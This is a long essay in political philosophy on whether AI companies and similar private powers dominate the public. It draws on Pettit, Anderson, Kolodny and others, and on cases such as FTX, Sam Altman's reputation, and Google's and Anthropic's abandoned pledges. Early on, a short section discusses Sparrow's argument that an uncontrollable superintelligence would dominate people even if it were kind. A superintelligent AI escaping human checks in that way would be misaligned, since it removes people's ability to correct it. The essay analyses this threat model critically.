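According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Romans distinguished domination by the state (*imperium*) from domination by private parties (*dominium*), so the theory has always covered private power as well as governments. Pettit's modern example is an employer who can fire staff at will. If he lets them say what they like at election time, they have latitude but not liberty. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit also counts multinational corporations among the bodies that should not dominate a people. Yet Pettit (2006) says the theory "does not cast a cold eye on commerce", presumably because a seller has little power over customers who can easily go elsewhere.

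Elizabeth Anderson develops the point about employers in *Private Government* (2017). She thinks a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. She calls it private when those in charge treat their decisions as none of their subjects' business. Many American workplaces fit, since managers can change the rules without notice and workers can neither vote them out nor appeal. Anderson answers the objection that workers are free to quit by saying that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. She discusses four protections for people under any government: the ability to leave, the rule of law, guaranteed rights and a say in decisions. The emptywheel blog post *Freedom And Equality*, which is about another of her essays, gives her definition of republican freedom as not being subject to another person's "arbitrary and unaccountable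 will".

Anderson's argument fits a technology company's staff better than its customers, because customers don't take orders. But a company that sets conditions on how people may use its product, and cuts off those who break them, governs its customers in a limited way. This is more serious when customers can't do without the product.

Emma Saunders-Hastings extends the worry to people with better motives than most employers. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), she argues that philanthropy can be generous and still damage equality between citizens. Donors may settle questions that the public should settle together, or attach conditions that treat recipients as unable to judge their own good. If a foundation pays for a city's schools on condition that it writes the curriculum, the children may learn more, but the city has lost a decision that belonged to it. A company can do similar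 damage even when it forgoes profit for the public benefit.

Refusals to supply a technology are harder for the theory to object to. For Pettit, interference means removing an option, penalising it or lying about it. A firm that has never supplied a hospital and declines to start has done none of these. But if the hospital has let its specialists go because it had the firm's software, and the firm then withdraws the software, the firm has removed an option. The republican complaint is therefore clearer against withdrawing a technology than against withholding it. To cover withholding, republicans have to appeal to need. Pettit says that people in urgent medical need may come to depend on "philanthropic or exploitative offers", which exposes them to domination. But his remedy is for the state to guarantee that people have what they need, and this might mean finding another supplier instead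 of controlling the first.

### Two applications to AI

Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue against building superintelligent AI. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers let them and might, with luck, become their pets. Researchers who worry about this have mostly tried to work out how to make such an AI care about people. Sparrow replies that people would still be pets even if the AI were kind. He thinks citizens can live freely under a powerful government only because they can demand reasons from it and stop it if the reasons don't convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so it would dominate people as long as it could harm them if it wanted to, even if it were certain never to want to. Sparrow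 accepts that an AI designed to be incapable of wanting this might be different, but he doubts that anyone could impose that limit on a superintelligence.

The paper discusses companies only briefly. Sparrow suspects that writers on friendly AI neglect domination partly because their funders already have vast power over the people who use their products. His main argument would need changes to apply to those funders, because it assumes that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit it, whereas a legislature can still pass laws to limit a company. A company's power is uncontrolled only to the extent that nobody has built controls or the company has become strong enough to escape them. The charge of domination is therefore weaker against companies than against superintelligence. The remedy is also less drastic, since regulation might be enough for a company, while Sparrow's remedy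 for superintelligence is to reconsider whether to research AI at all.

Matthew Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) is directly about companies, though its evidence comes from advertising and social media. Hamilton argues that algorithms dominate people individually and politically. In one individual case, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements won't spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he changes his behaviour for fear of what the algorithm will do, much as a slave humours a master. A more serious case is a Facebook experiment in which people posted more positive or more negative messages depending on what the company put in their feeds. Hamilton's political cases include Musk's decision to comply with Turkish demands to censor posts on X before an election, and OpenAI's decision to cut off Victor Miller, who had used ChatGPT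 to create a chatbot candidate for mayor. Hamilton thinks OpenAI's decision may have been reasonable, but the company still made it alone.

He considers the objection that people can leave these platforms. He answers that avoiding Google's data collection would mean giving up most of the internet, and that people who leave must still live under politicians whom other users elected. He also admits that recent research has eased some fears about how social media affects people's opinions, but he thinks the companies' ability to influence those opinions is objectionable anyway.

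Parts of this go further than Pettit's theory. An advertisement that spoils a proposal hardly touches a basic liberty, and influencing someone's mood is not always interference. Hamilton often describes algorithms as dominating people, although he cites Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no will. The complaint has to be about the people who control them. It is also uncertain whether the argument extends to frontier models as long as customers have substitutes. It extends best to deception, which Pettit counts as a form of interference. Millions of people ask AI models for information, and whoever trains a model could make it mislead them. Amodei's own warning that AI companies could "brainwash" their users describes this kind of power.

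### Does anything matter besides the odds?

On Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer's simpler view of freedom, people are unfree to do something only if others would prevent them. How free they are overall depends on which combinations of actions are open to them and how likely others are to block those combinations. This explains what is wrong with most slavery without mentioning domination. A slave who must flatter his master to escape a beating can speak his mind or go unbeaten, but not both. Carter argues that because unchecked power usually makes interference more likely, his theory and Pettit's will in practice lead to the same judgments about how free people are.

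They disagree when interference is very unlikely. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who is far stronger and cleverer than anyone in the nearby village. The giant could rule the village, but he is a recluse who has no wish to rule anyone, so there is practically no chance that he will interfere with the villagers. Republicans apparently have to say that he dominates them, and Kramer finds this incredible.

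Lovett and Pettit accept that someone with an unhindered ability to interfere dominates others even if he is too benevolent to use it. But they deny that they neglect probability. The chance of interference is the chance that the powerful party wants to interfere, multiplied by the chance that he succeeds if he wants to:

P(interference) = P(wants to) × P(succeeds, if he wants to)

Carter and Kramer care about the product of the two factors, while republicans want the second to be as low as possible whatever the first is. Pettit distinguishes a probability-based concern about what may happen from a power-based concern about being at someone's mercy, which remains even when the probability-based concern shrinks.

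The giant is a better test of this than the slave. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery is "heavily overdetermined". Masters could sell slaves, and the law gave slaves no standing, so some of our reaction to the kindly master may have little to do with his unused power. The giant has only the unused power, and he seems much less objectionable. But the giant was born with his strength, while a company holds its power through property rights, contracts and company law, which other people made and could change. Those people can reasonably ask why their laws should leave them at its mercy.

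### Could everyone else gang up on you?

Simpson accepts, for the sake of argument, that only external checks prevent domination, and tries to show that nobody could then ever be free. He imagines a slave with three masters. No single master is strong enough to interfere with him, but any two together are. If one master is ready to interfere and the other two are benevolent, the slave depends on the goodwill of each of those two. If all three are benevolent, Simpson thinks the slave is still unfree, because it remains sensible for him to ingratiate himself with them. Two masters would now have to turn against him instead of one, but he still relies on their goodwill.

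Any group strong enough to overpower someone is in the same position as the three masters. Simpson's example is a Dalit, a member of India's lowest castes, drawing water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. If the villagers have sincerely given up their belief in caste, he is safe, but only because of their moral convictions. By Pettit's standard, this internal restraint doesn't make him free.

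Republicans can't easily reply that an unorganised crowd has no real power, because they rely on the people's ability to resist a government that goes bad, which is also a power no individual has alone. Either the people have this power and can use it against any individual, or they don't and the state dominates everyone. Simpson concludes that freedom depends partly on other people's virtue.

Lovett and Pettit answer with a woman who jogs through a park each evening. Two of the people living nearby could overpower her if they acted together. But even two who want to can't do it unless each knows that the other wants to and both know of a plan. Sounding out a neighbour about an assault is risky, so in a healthy society most would-be pairs never get that far, and they don't yet dominate the jogger, though they might come to. By contrast, white customers in a segregated southern café in the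 early twentieth century each knew that the others would help to throw out a black customer, so they dominated him even if they left him alone. Lovett and Pettit think citizens can meet the same conditions for resisting a government, if everyone knows that protesters will find support, without being organised to attack any particular person.

This reply works better for the jogger than for the slave. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave may have good reason to fear his uncoordinated masters, because they could easily begin to coordinate. They attribute this fear to the probability of future domination rather than to present domination, but the slave might not care about the difference.

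The objection doesn't help a company much, because a company is already organised. Its managers meet, make plans and give orders, so it passes every test that the strangers in the park fail. Simpson's conclusion does help it a little, because if freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue, a powerful actor's good character must matter somewhat. But he argues that virtue is necessary for freedom, which leaves open whether it would be enough without any check. The people who run the check also need some virtue, because a regulator protects nobody if it never uses its powers.

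### Results alone

In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), the philosopher Richard Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power. He thinks people should have power over others only if this leads to better outcomes than the alternatives, where outcomes include how well everyone's other rights are protected. Democracy is justified when, and because, it does best by this measure. Applied to a company, the same reasoning would allow unchecked control if checks made things worse overall. Estlund objects that knowing best doesn't make anyone the boss, but Arneson's view would still justify an expert's rule if it produced the best results.

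Republicans can reply that Arneson would then have to approve of a kind master whose slaves were better off than they would be if free. He could accept this and say that such masters hardly ever exist, so he would still condemn slavery in practice. But republicans want to condemn the master however well his slaves fare.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Lovett and Pettit say that republicans usually value non-domination because it is connected with people's well-being. If so, someone who judges power by its results could count living at another's mercy as one of the bad results. The remaining dispute is over how much weight to give it and whether large enough benefits could outweigh it. Pettit himself says that freedom as non-domination isn't the only value.

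### Is the real wrong inferiority?

Niko Kolodny agrees with republicans that something is wrong with the kindly master, but he disagrees about what it is. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people have a claim not to stand beneath another person in a social hierarchy. As Pettit sets out the view, someone may be an inferior because another person has power over her, has more power than she does over third parties, or enjoys more regard without deserving it. These inequalities are less bad, or not bad at all, when they are, for example, brief, limited to one part of life, easy to escape or subject to rules that treat everyone as equals.

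Kolodny thinks that only a human being can be another person's superior, and that ranking a person below a collective body is a category mistake. Oddly, this means that a company cannot be anyone's superior, although the founder who controls it can. Cooper's question about who had elected Amodei and Altman fits this theory better than a question about Anthropic and OpenAI would, because it was about individuals.

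Character also matters more to Kolodny than to Pettit. Lovett and Pettit quote an earlier paper by Kolodny in which powerful people who are "resolutely disposed to refrain" from using their power may avoid subordinating others. Pettit thinks Kolodny's later theory also lets the stronger party undo the hierarchy by neither using the power nor endorsing it. He objects that people mind being vulnerable to the powerful, not just ranking below them. This seems right about the doctor who depends on the stroke firm, because she would be no less exposed if a committee rather than a founder could punish her hospital for what she said.

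### Two firms with the same chance of abuse

Suppose that two countries each have a single supplier of stroke software, Alder in one and Birch in the other. Either supplier could abuse its power by threatening to withdraw the software from hospitals whose doctors criticise it. Alder's directors are decent people, with a 1% chance in any year of wanting to make the threat, but nobody outside the firm can remove them and nothing would stop them. Birch's directors are worse, with a 5% chance of wanting to, but a regulator can remove them and stops four in five attempts before they take effect. Each firm therefore has a 1% chance per year of committing the abuse.

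Carter and Kramer would say that the two firms leave doctors equally free if everything else is equal, including how long and how bad any abuses would be. But those abuses would probably differ. A 1% yearly chance of abuse adds up to about 40% over fifty years, and the regulator could remove Birch's directors after the first abuse, while Alder's could carry on. This gives Carter and Kramer a reason to prefer Birch, but only because the regulator's power to remove its directors reduces how much interference doctors can expect.

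Pettit would say that Alder dominates the doctors in its country more than Birch dominates those in its own. If they wanted to punish a hospital, Alder's directors would certainly succeed, while Birch's would have one chance in five. That chance may still be enough to keep a doctor quiet, so Birch might fail the eyeball test as well. Pettit would also want to know who controls the regulator. If a minister could use it to punish hospitals at will, the minister would dominate the doctors in place of the directors.

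Simpson would say that doctors in both countries depend on other people's virtue, on the directors' in Alder's country and partly on the regulator's in Birch's. He could still think that Birch's doctors were better protected. Kolodny's objection would depend on who runs each firm. He has a clear objection if a single founder runs Alder and the doctors defer to her, and a weaker one if a board with no dominant member runs it. The power to remove Birch's directors would moderate any similar inequality there.

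Arneson would rate the firms equally unless their results differed. If Alder's chance of abuse fell to 0.9% and nothing else changed, he would prefer Alder. Pettit would still think Birch's doctors were freer, although he could agree that a large enough difference in harm would matter more.

### What depends on accepting non-domination

People who reject Pettit's theory can still accept much of the practical case for checks. Carter, Kramer and Arneson all have reason to want an outside body that makes abuse rarer, shorter or milder without doing greater harm itself. Carter and Kramer can also object when doctors keep quiet for fear of losing a supplier, because those doctors already have fewer options, whatever the supplier does later. Kolodny can object to a founder whom nobody can remove. Estlund's point that expertise doesn't confer authority doesn't rely on a theory of freedom.

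The claim that a perfectly reliable company would still make people less free depends on non-domination. Suppose there were no chance that Alder would abuse its power, and no doctor changed her behaviour because of that power. Carter, Kramer and Arneson would have no complaint, and Kolodny might have one only if the firm's position gave somebody higher standing than everyone else. Only Pettit would say that the doctors still lacked freedom. The claim that further proof of a company's good character is irrelevant also depends on non-domination. On the other theories, such proof matters a good deal because it lowers the expected harm.

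Accepting non-domination doesn't settle what to do about a particular company either. Someone could agree that an unchecked company dominates people and still leave it unchecked for a time, if the only available check were a government that would dominate them more. Someone who rejects non-domination can accept premise 3 for a company that is certain to behave well, but no real company is. To rely on the premise in practice, outsiders would have to know that the chance of abuse was low and would stay low.

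## Can outsiders know who is trustworthy, and does it last?

Outsiders can rarely observe a company's honesty directly, so they have to judge it from signs such as a stated mission, respected backers or a founder who gives money away. Trustworthy firms usually show these signs, but untrustworthy firms have a strong incentive to show them too, because a good reputation attracts customers and investors and makes regulators more lenient.

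Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of the people who might control a technology are trustworthy, and that 90% of the trustworthy people and 60% of the untrustworthy ones show reassuring signs. Among 100 candidates, 72 of the 80 trustworthy people and 12 of the 20 untrustworthy ones would show the signs. Of these 84 people, 72, or about 86%, deserve trust. Seeing the signs would therefore raise an observer's confidence by only about six points, from 80% to 86%.

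The result depends mostly on how well the untrustworthy can imitate the trustworthy:

| Untrustworthy candidates who show the signs | Confidence if the signs are present | Confidence if they are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 31% |
| 30% | 92% | 36% |
| 60% | 86% | 50% |
| 90% | 80% | 80% |

In the 60% row, a missing sign of trustworthiness is much more informative than a present one, so reputation is more useful for ruling people out than for confirming that they can be trusted. A second sign with the same error rates would raise confidence to 90%, but only if it were independent of the first. Endorsements often aren't independent. If one investor backs a founder because another already has, the second endorsement adds no evidence.

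A sign of trustworthiness is stronger evidence when an untrustworthy actor would lose a lot by showing it. Letting an outside auditor publish whatever it finds takes some of an honest firm's time and causes it some embarrassment, but it could ruin a dishonest firm. So a firm's willingness to accept an external check is better evidence of its trustworthiness than its mission statement. Refusal doesn't prove that a firm is untrustworthy, because an honest firm may have trade secrets to protect or good reason to fear the auditor.

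### Sam Bankman-Fried's reputation

Sam Bankman-Fried showed nearly all the signs of trustworthiness that outsiders look for. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, and by early 2022 investors, including the venture capital firm Sequoia and a Canadian teachers' pension fund, valued it at $32 billion. He was a well-known supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and he promised to give away almost all of his fortune. He also asked Congress to regulate his industry.

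FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, owing customers about $8 billion that it did not have. Much of their money had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Sam Bankman-Fried's donations were real, but they cost him little compared with what the reputation was worth, especially as he was spending other people's money. The way he ran his companies was more useful evidence. John Ray, the insolvency specialist who took over FTX and had earlier handled the remains of Enron, told the bankruptcy court that many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting. An investor could have discovered this by asking for the minutes. FTX's investors were professionals with a lot of money at stake and more access than the public has to any AI company,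 so their failure suggests that other outsiders would also struggle to judge who is trustworthy.

FTX is a single case, remembered because it ended badly. Many founders with similar reputations have defrauded nobody, as one would expect if most people who show signs of trustworthiness are trustworthy. Bankman-Fried may have sincerely wanted to do good and thought the good he planned to do justified gambling with deposits. If so, outsiders who trusted his intentions judged them correctly, but relying on premise 2, that a trustworthy actor will use power well, would still have misled them unless they had also checked his honesty about money.

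### The argument over Sam Altman

In April 2026 the New Yorker published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", a 16,000-word profile of OpenAI's chief executive by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The two reporters discuss it with a Lawfare editor in Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the profile draws on memos by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, which the reporters describe as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". A columnist for The Brussels Times says the profile portrays Altman as a man who tells people what they want to hear, often at the expense of the truth. Colleagues also accused him of bypassing safety protocols, and the board tried to dismiss him in 2023.

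A few days after the profile was published, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and he replied to the profile in a blog post about the attack. TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend* quotes him calling the article "incendiary". In the passages quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, he was proud of having refused to give Elon Musk unilateral control of OpenAI. He called himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation" and regretted being "conflict-averse" and handling himself badly in the dispute with his former board, but he did not admit in these passages to deceiving anyone.

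Readers of the profile have to judge testimony they can't check. Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, remarks on its "tons of anonymous attestations" to Altman's duplicity. The two best-known witnesses now lead rival companies and would benefit if people stopped trusting OpenAI, but they compiled their memos as OpenAI staff, before either had a company to promote. Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, says the reporting makes the case against Altman "significantly more strongly" than before, but he has argued for years that Altman shouldn't be trusted, so his agreement adds little independent support.

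It is also hard to tell a dishonest manager from one who hates arguments, because either may make conflicting promises to people who want opposite things. The difference matters a great deal in judging Altman's character, but it matters less to people who depend on OpenAI, since in either case they can't rely on what he tells them. O'Neill counts reliability as part of trustworthiness, so even the faults Altman admits to are relevant.

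People who have dealt with the heads of AI companies in person also disagree about who is trustworthy. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* advises governments against plans that need these executives' consent. It is a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The page's writers say that at least one of them has engaged with every leading lab head, and that only Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has consistently kept his word. They have low confidence in this view, partly because other people feared Hassabis enough to start companies to beat him. Musk was among those who feared him. If people with this much access can't agree about Hassabis, legislators with much less will not find it easier to judge him.

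### What the polls measure

Polls suggest that most people don't trust the industry. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that 33% of American adults in a November survey had confidence in the leaders of tech companies, a lower share than for the other groups Pew asked about. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 American adults earlier in the year, only 5% thought that organisations representing their interests were driving AI development, and 47% thought the opposite. Use of AI is rising despite this distrust, so it is poor evidence of trust. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 51% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll used AI for research, up from 37% in April 2025.

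Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) is a press release from a consultancy that advises companies on public opinion and so has a reason to emphasise bad news. It describes a May survey that asked 1,566 registered voters which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Some 59% chose none or were unsure, and Google led with 10%. Negative views of Amodei outnumbered positive ones by 33 points, and those of Altman by 51. Most voters (83%) also distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly, though 58% wanted more federal regulation.

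A YouGov survey found that 59% of people in Britain have an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. The figure is 76% among people who never use AI, while people who use it daily are slightly more positive than negative. YouGov concludes that people who use AI more are more likely to have a positive opinion of the companies, which may be partly because people who dislike the companies avoid their products.

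These polls undermine any claim that the public has knowingly agreed to leave these firms in charge because it trusts them. They don't show that the companies are untrustworthy, because respondents can't see inside them any better than anyone else, and familiarity seems to influence the answers. In the Veleonis survey, voters liked Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, which they knew from shopping, phones, search and office software, and disliked Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X.

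### How long it lasts

Even if outsiders judge an actor correctly, they have judged it only as it is now. Suppose, again with an invented number, that a trustworthy actor has a 97% chance of remaining so through each year. Its chance of remaining trustworthy for ten years is then 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74%, and for twenty years about 54%. If outsiders were only 86% sure that the actor was trustworthy to begin with, their confidence that it is trustworthy today and will stay so for ten years should be about 63%.

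Dependence on several companies makes this worse. If five companies each have the same 97% chance of remaining trustworthy in any given year, and their chances are independent, the probability that all five remain trustworthy for ten years is about 22%. This matters for a technology such as frontier AI, where one careless developer could harm people who never dealt with it.

The 3% yearly risk could have three sources: the people in charge might change, come under pressure without changing, or be replaced. A risk of about 1% a year from each would produce the total. The calculation assumes that the risk is constant and that trustworthiness, once lost, is never regained, which is too simple. A defender could add that a firm with a long good record has shown it is less likely than average to become untrustworthy. This is fair if the record includes times when the firm could have gained from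 misconduct, because ten honest years with little power reveal less about how it will behave with a great deal.

### What power did to some students

In his blog post about the attack on his house, Altman compared the AI industry's power struggles to the "Ring of Power" (The Decoder, *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*), which in Tolkien's novels corrupts even well-meaning people who carry it. It is hard to tell from real leaders whether power corrupts, because people who are already corrupt may be more likely to seek it. (If so, 80% was also a generous guess for the share of trustworthy candidates.) *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by assigning power at random.

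Their first experiment used 478 business students in Switzerland, of whom 162 became leaders. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to divide money with followers who had no say. In one version, the default gave the leader 220 points and a single follower 190. The leader could keep this split, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 more points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, in which they gained 150 points and the followers lost 180. Some also had three followers instead of one. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose one of the two selfish options, both of which left the group poorer overall.

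| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment tested whether power would make people break their own rules. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and about 3% chose the selfish option. Then 168 of them led groups through fifteen rounds, and 72 received more followers and later the fourth option. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 47% of those whose power stayed low never chose a selfish option in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

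Leaders who had scored higher on an honesty questionnaire behaved better at the start, but their honesty didn't measurably protect them from the effect of more power. That effect was largest among leaders with high testosterone. The honesty finding needs some caution, because a moderate protective effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 168. Bendahan and colleagues also cite earlier work by Katherine DeCelles and others, in which power led to self-interest mainly among people who didn't see being moral as an important part of their identity.

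The experiments differ greatly from running a company. The students divided modest sums, didn't know which fellow students they were hurting and had no chance of being caught, whereas a chief executive has a reputation to lose and far more to gain. The fourth option was also more tempting than the third, and having more followers meant that each lost less. So some leaders may have been just as selfish from the start and only needed a bigger reward or less guilt to act on it. The change happened within a single session, so it is better evidence about temptation than about a lasting change of character.

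University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes a later study that comes closer to measuring character. The researchers told all 206 participants that they had the best leadership score, but told only half that they would be the "boss" and would control their subordinates' rewards. Participants with high testosterone tended to become more narcissistic when they had power, particularly in their sense of entitlement. This fits the earlier result but doesn't replicate it, because the task was different. Both studies measured people soon after they received power, so neither shows how ten years of it would affect them.

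The 47% figure may be the biggest problem for the argument from trustworthiness, because it means that more than half of the leaders who received no extra power also broke their stated rule at least once. People's sincere statements about how a leader should behave were therefore a weak guide to their own behaviour even without extra power, and extra power made them a weaker one.

### Pressure and replacement

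Someone whose character never changes may still act differently when acting well requires a greater sacrifice. A founder who would delay a launch by a month when her company has no rivals may refuse if the delay would lose the company its market to a rival. Outsiders who knew her well before she faced competition would have learned little about how she would act under it.

A trustworthy leader can be replaced. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and its investor Microsoft would resist and might replace him with someone who would keep the money coming in. On this view, a chief executive's good character protects the public only while it is compatible with what investors want. Founders who keep voting control are less exposed to this pressure, but they are also harder to remove if they get worse, and they eventually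 retire or die.

A promise can address both problems, because it can commit a company in advance and bind whoever runs it later. But two well-known promises by AI companies have not lasted.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google then published AI principles with a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025.

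In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, including on national security. Under the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Human Rights Watch objected that Google had abandoned its own red lines. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led the company's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that Google would probably now work on technology that could kill people.

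*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes Hassabis as the executive who can best be trusted to keep his word. Time reported in 2024 that when he and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise that the military would not use its technology. He may have changed his mind about military use. Russia's invasion of Ukraine persuaded many people that democracies needed better weapons, and someone can hold that view without being corrupt. But anyone who relied on the pledge because they trusted Hassabis would have been relying on his opinions not changing, as well as on his honesty.

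### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched safety measures to how dangerous a model was, and Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It committed instead to publishing safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

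The company argued that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone. This is the same argument that somebody worse would otherwise have the power, applied to the company's own promise.

Critics replied that the promise was supposed to withstand competition. The AI policy newsletter Transformer headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found the change understandable, but he took it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing the risks were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

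The 2023 policy did allow Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. Anthropic could also have included an exception from the start for ordinary competition from other companies, which was much more likely. That would have made the promise more accurate but much less reassuring.

### Bad faith or good judgement?

A surgeon who promises to operate on Friday uses good judgement if she cancels because a new scan shows an infection, since the infection bears on the purpose of the promise. But she breaks her word if she cancels because a richer patient wants the slot, since that only changes what she gives up by keeping the promise. The case against her would be stronger still if she had promised Friday in order to stop the first patient going elsewhere.

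When a company's public reason and its financial interest both support a decision, outsiders can't tell which one led to it, and the company's managers may not know either. Google can say that the world has become more dangerous, which bears on whether refusing to build weapons is right, but it also stood to gain military contracts. Anthropic can say that pausing alone would no longer reduce the risk, which was the purpose of a pause, but it also avoided losing ground to its rivals.

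Outsiders can learn something from how a company revises a promise. A company acting in good faith would say in advance what would release it from the promise, announce any change before breaking the old rule, and offer some comparable protection to those who relied on it. Unlike FTX, Anthropic announced its change openly, and its new reports may give outsiders more information than they had before. But a report about a dangerous model doesn't protect people as a pause would. Google also published its new principles, but they replaced a specific ban with a general standard that Google applies to itself.

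A revision should therefore lower outsiders' confidence, but not by much. Suppose competition would lead half of trustworthy firms and nine in ten untrustworthy ones to drop such a pledge. Someone who was 86% confident that a firm was trustworthy should be about 77% confident after it drops the pledge. These numbers are invented, but the drop in confidence will be modest whenever trustworthy firms also have good reasons to change course.

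People who relied on the pledge lost much more than nine points, because the pledge is gone whatever the motive was. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound", since whoever can bind can also release. A public promise binds a company slightly more, because breaking it brings criticism and perhaps resignations. But nobody outside Google or Anthropic could make the company keep its promise, so neither promise was an external check.

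### Hume's knave

Hume's advice to suppose that every man is a knave comes from his essay *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). He used "knave" to mean someone who pursues only his private interest, and he did not think people really were like that. He found it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics" and "false in fact", and tried to explain why.

His explanation was that people are generally more honest in private life than as members of a group. Honour restrains an individual, who cares what others think of him. But a member of a party can count on his own side's approval for whatever serves its cause, and he soon stops caring what opponents say. This could apply to a company with a strong sense of mission, where every employee is decent and colleagues praise decisions that outsiders would find alarming. Checking each employee's character would not reveal the problem.

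The maxim recommends arrangements that would still work if a knave were in charge, preferably because behaving well would serve the knave's own interest. For an AI company, this means asking what would happen if the worst plausible future chief executive inherited the company's present powers. The answer doesn't depend on how good the current chief executive is, so outsiders can decide what anyone in Altman's position should be able to do without first settling the dispute over him.

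Under Hume's maxim, character still matters in choosing leaders. A good leader will do better in situations the rules don't cover, and a technology this new creates many of them. The maxim also doesn't require treating everyone with open suspicion, which might crowd out the goodwill that a company's staff already have. Hume was writing about members of Parliament, so the maxim applies just as much to the officials who would supervise the company.

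## What happened when earlier critical systems were left to trusted private hands?

Hume wanted institutions that would still work if a knave took charge. People have often relied on particular private actors instead, and three of these arrangements now serve as precedents in arguments about technology companies. The banker J. P. Morgan acted as emergency lender to American finance before the country had a central bank. The computer scientist Jon Postel ran the internet's naming system largely on his personal authority. The East India Company, a trading firm owned by shareholders in London, governed Bengal. Institutions with more formal rules eventually replaced all three, although Morgan and Postel still have many admirers.

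### Morgan and the Panic of 1907

In the late nineteenth century, the United States had no central bank to lend to banks that ran short of cash. *Bailouts* (Moen and Rodgers, 2025) recounts how J. P. Morgan organised private rescues instead. Nobody had appointed him to do this. Financial History (2023) attributes his success to his reputation, network and experience of earlier crises, which led other bankers to join in when he asked.

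The panic of October 1907 began when two speculators lost heavily trying to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors ran on the banks linked to the speculators and then on New York's trust companies. Trust companies competed with banks for deposits but kept only about 5% of them in cash, compared with 25% at national banks. The New York Clearing House, an association of banks, lent to its members in emergencies, but most trust companies weren't members. *The Panic of 1907*, by Moen and Tallman, reports that the Clearing House turned down a request to help the Knickerbocker Trust on 21 October, and that the next request went to J.P. Morgan.

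Morgan sent Benjamin Strong, a young banker, to examine the Knickerbocker's books. Strong couldn't tell in the time he had whether it was solvent, so Morgan refused to lend. The Knickerbocker closed the next day, after depositors had withdrawn nearly $8 million, and the runs spread. Morgan then changed his mind and supported another trust company. The interest rate on overnight loans to stockbrokers jumped from 9.5% to 70% in a day, and reached 100% two days later. Morgan collected cash from large firms and had it delivered to the stock exchange, which stayed open. The Clearing House took five days to set up its own emergency lending.

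Morgan's contribution to the recovery is hard to measure. Financial History cites an estimate that he deployed about $96 million, mostly in New York. Treasury Secretary George Cortelyou deposited between $54 million and $64 million in banks across the country. Moen and Tallman think gold imports were instrumental in reviving the New York market. SUERF's *On the Origins of the Federal Reserve System and Its Structure* likewise credits Morgan's group with the immediate relief and gold with the eventual relief. Even so, American industrial output fell by 17% in 1908.

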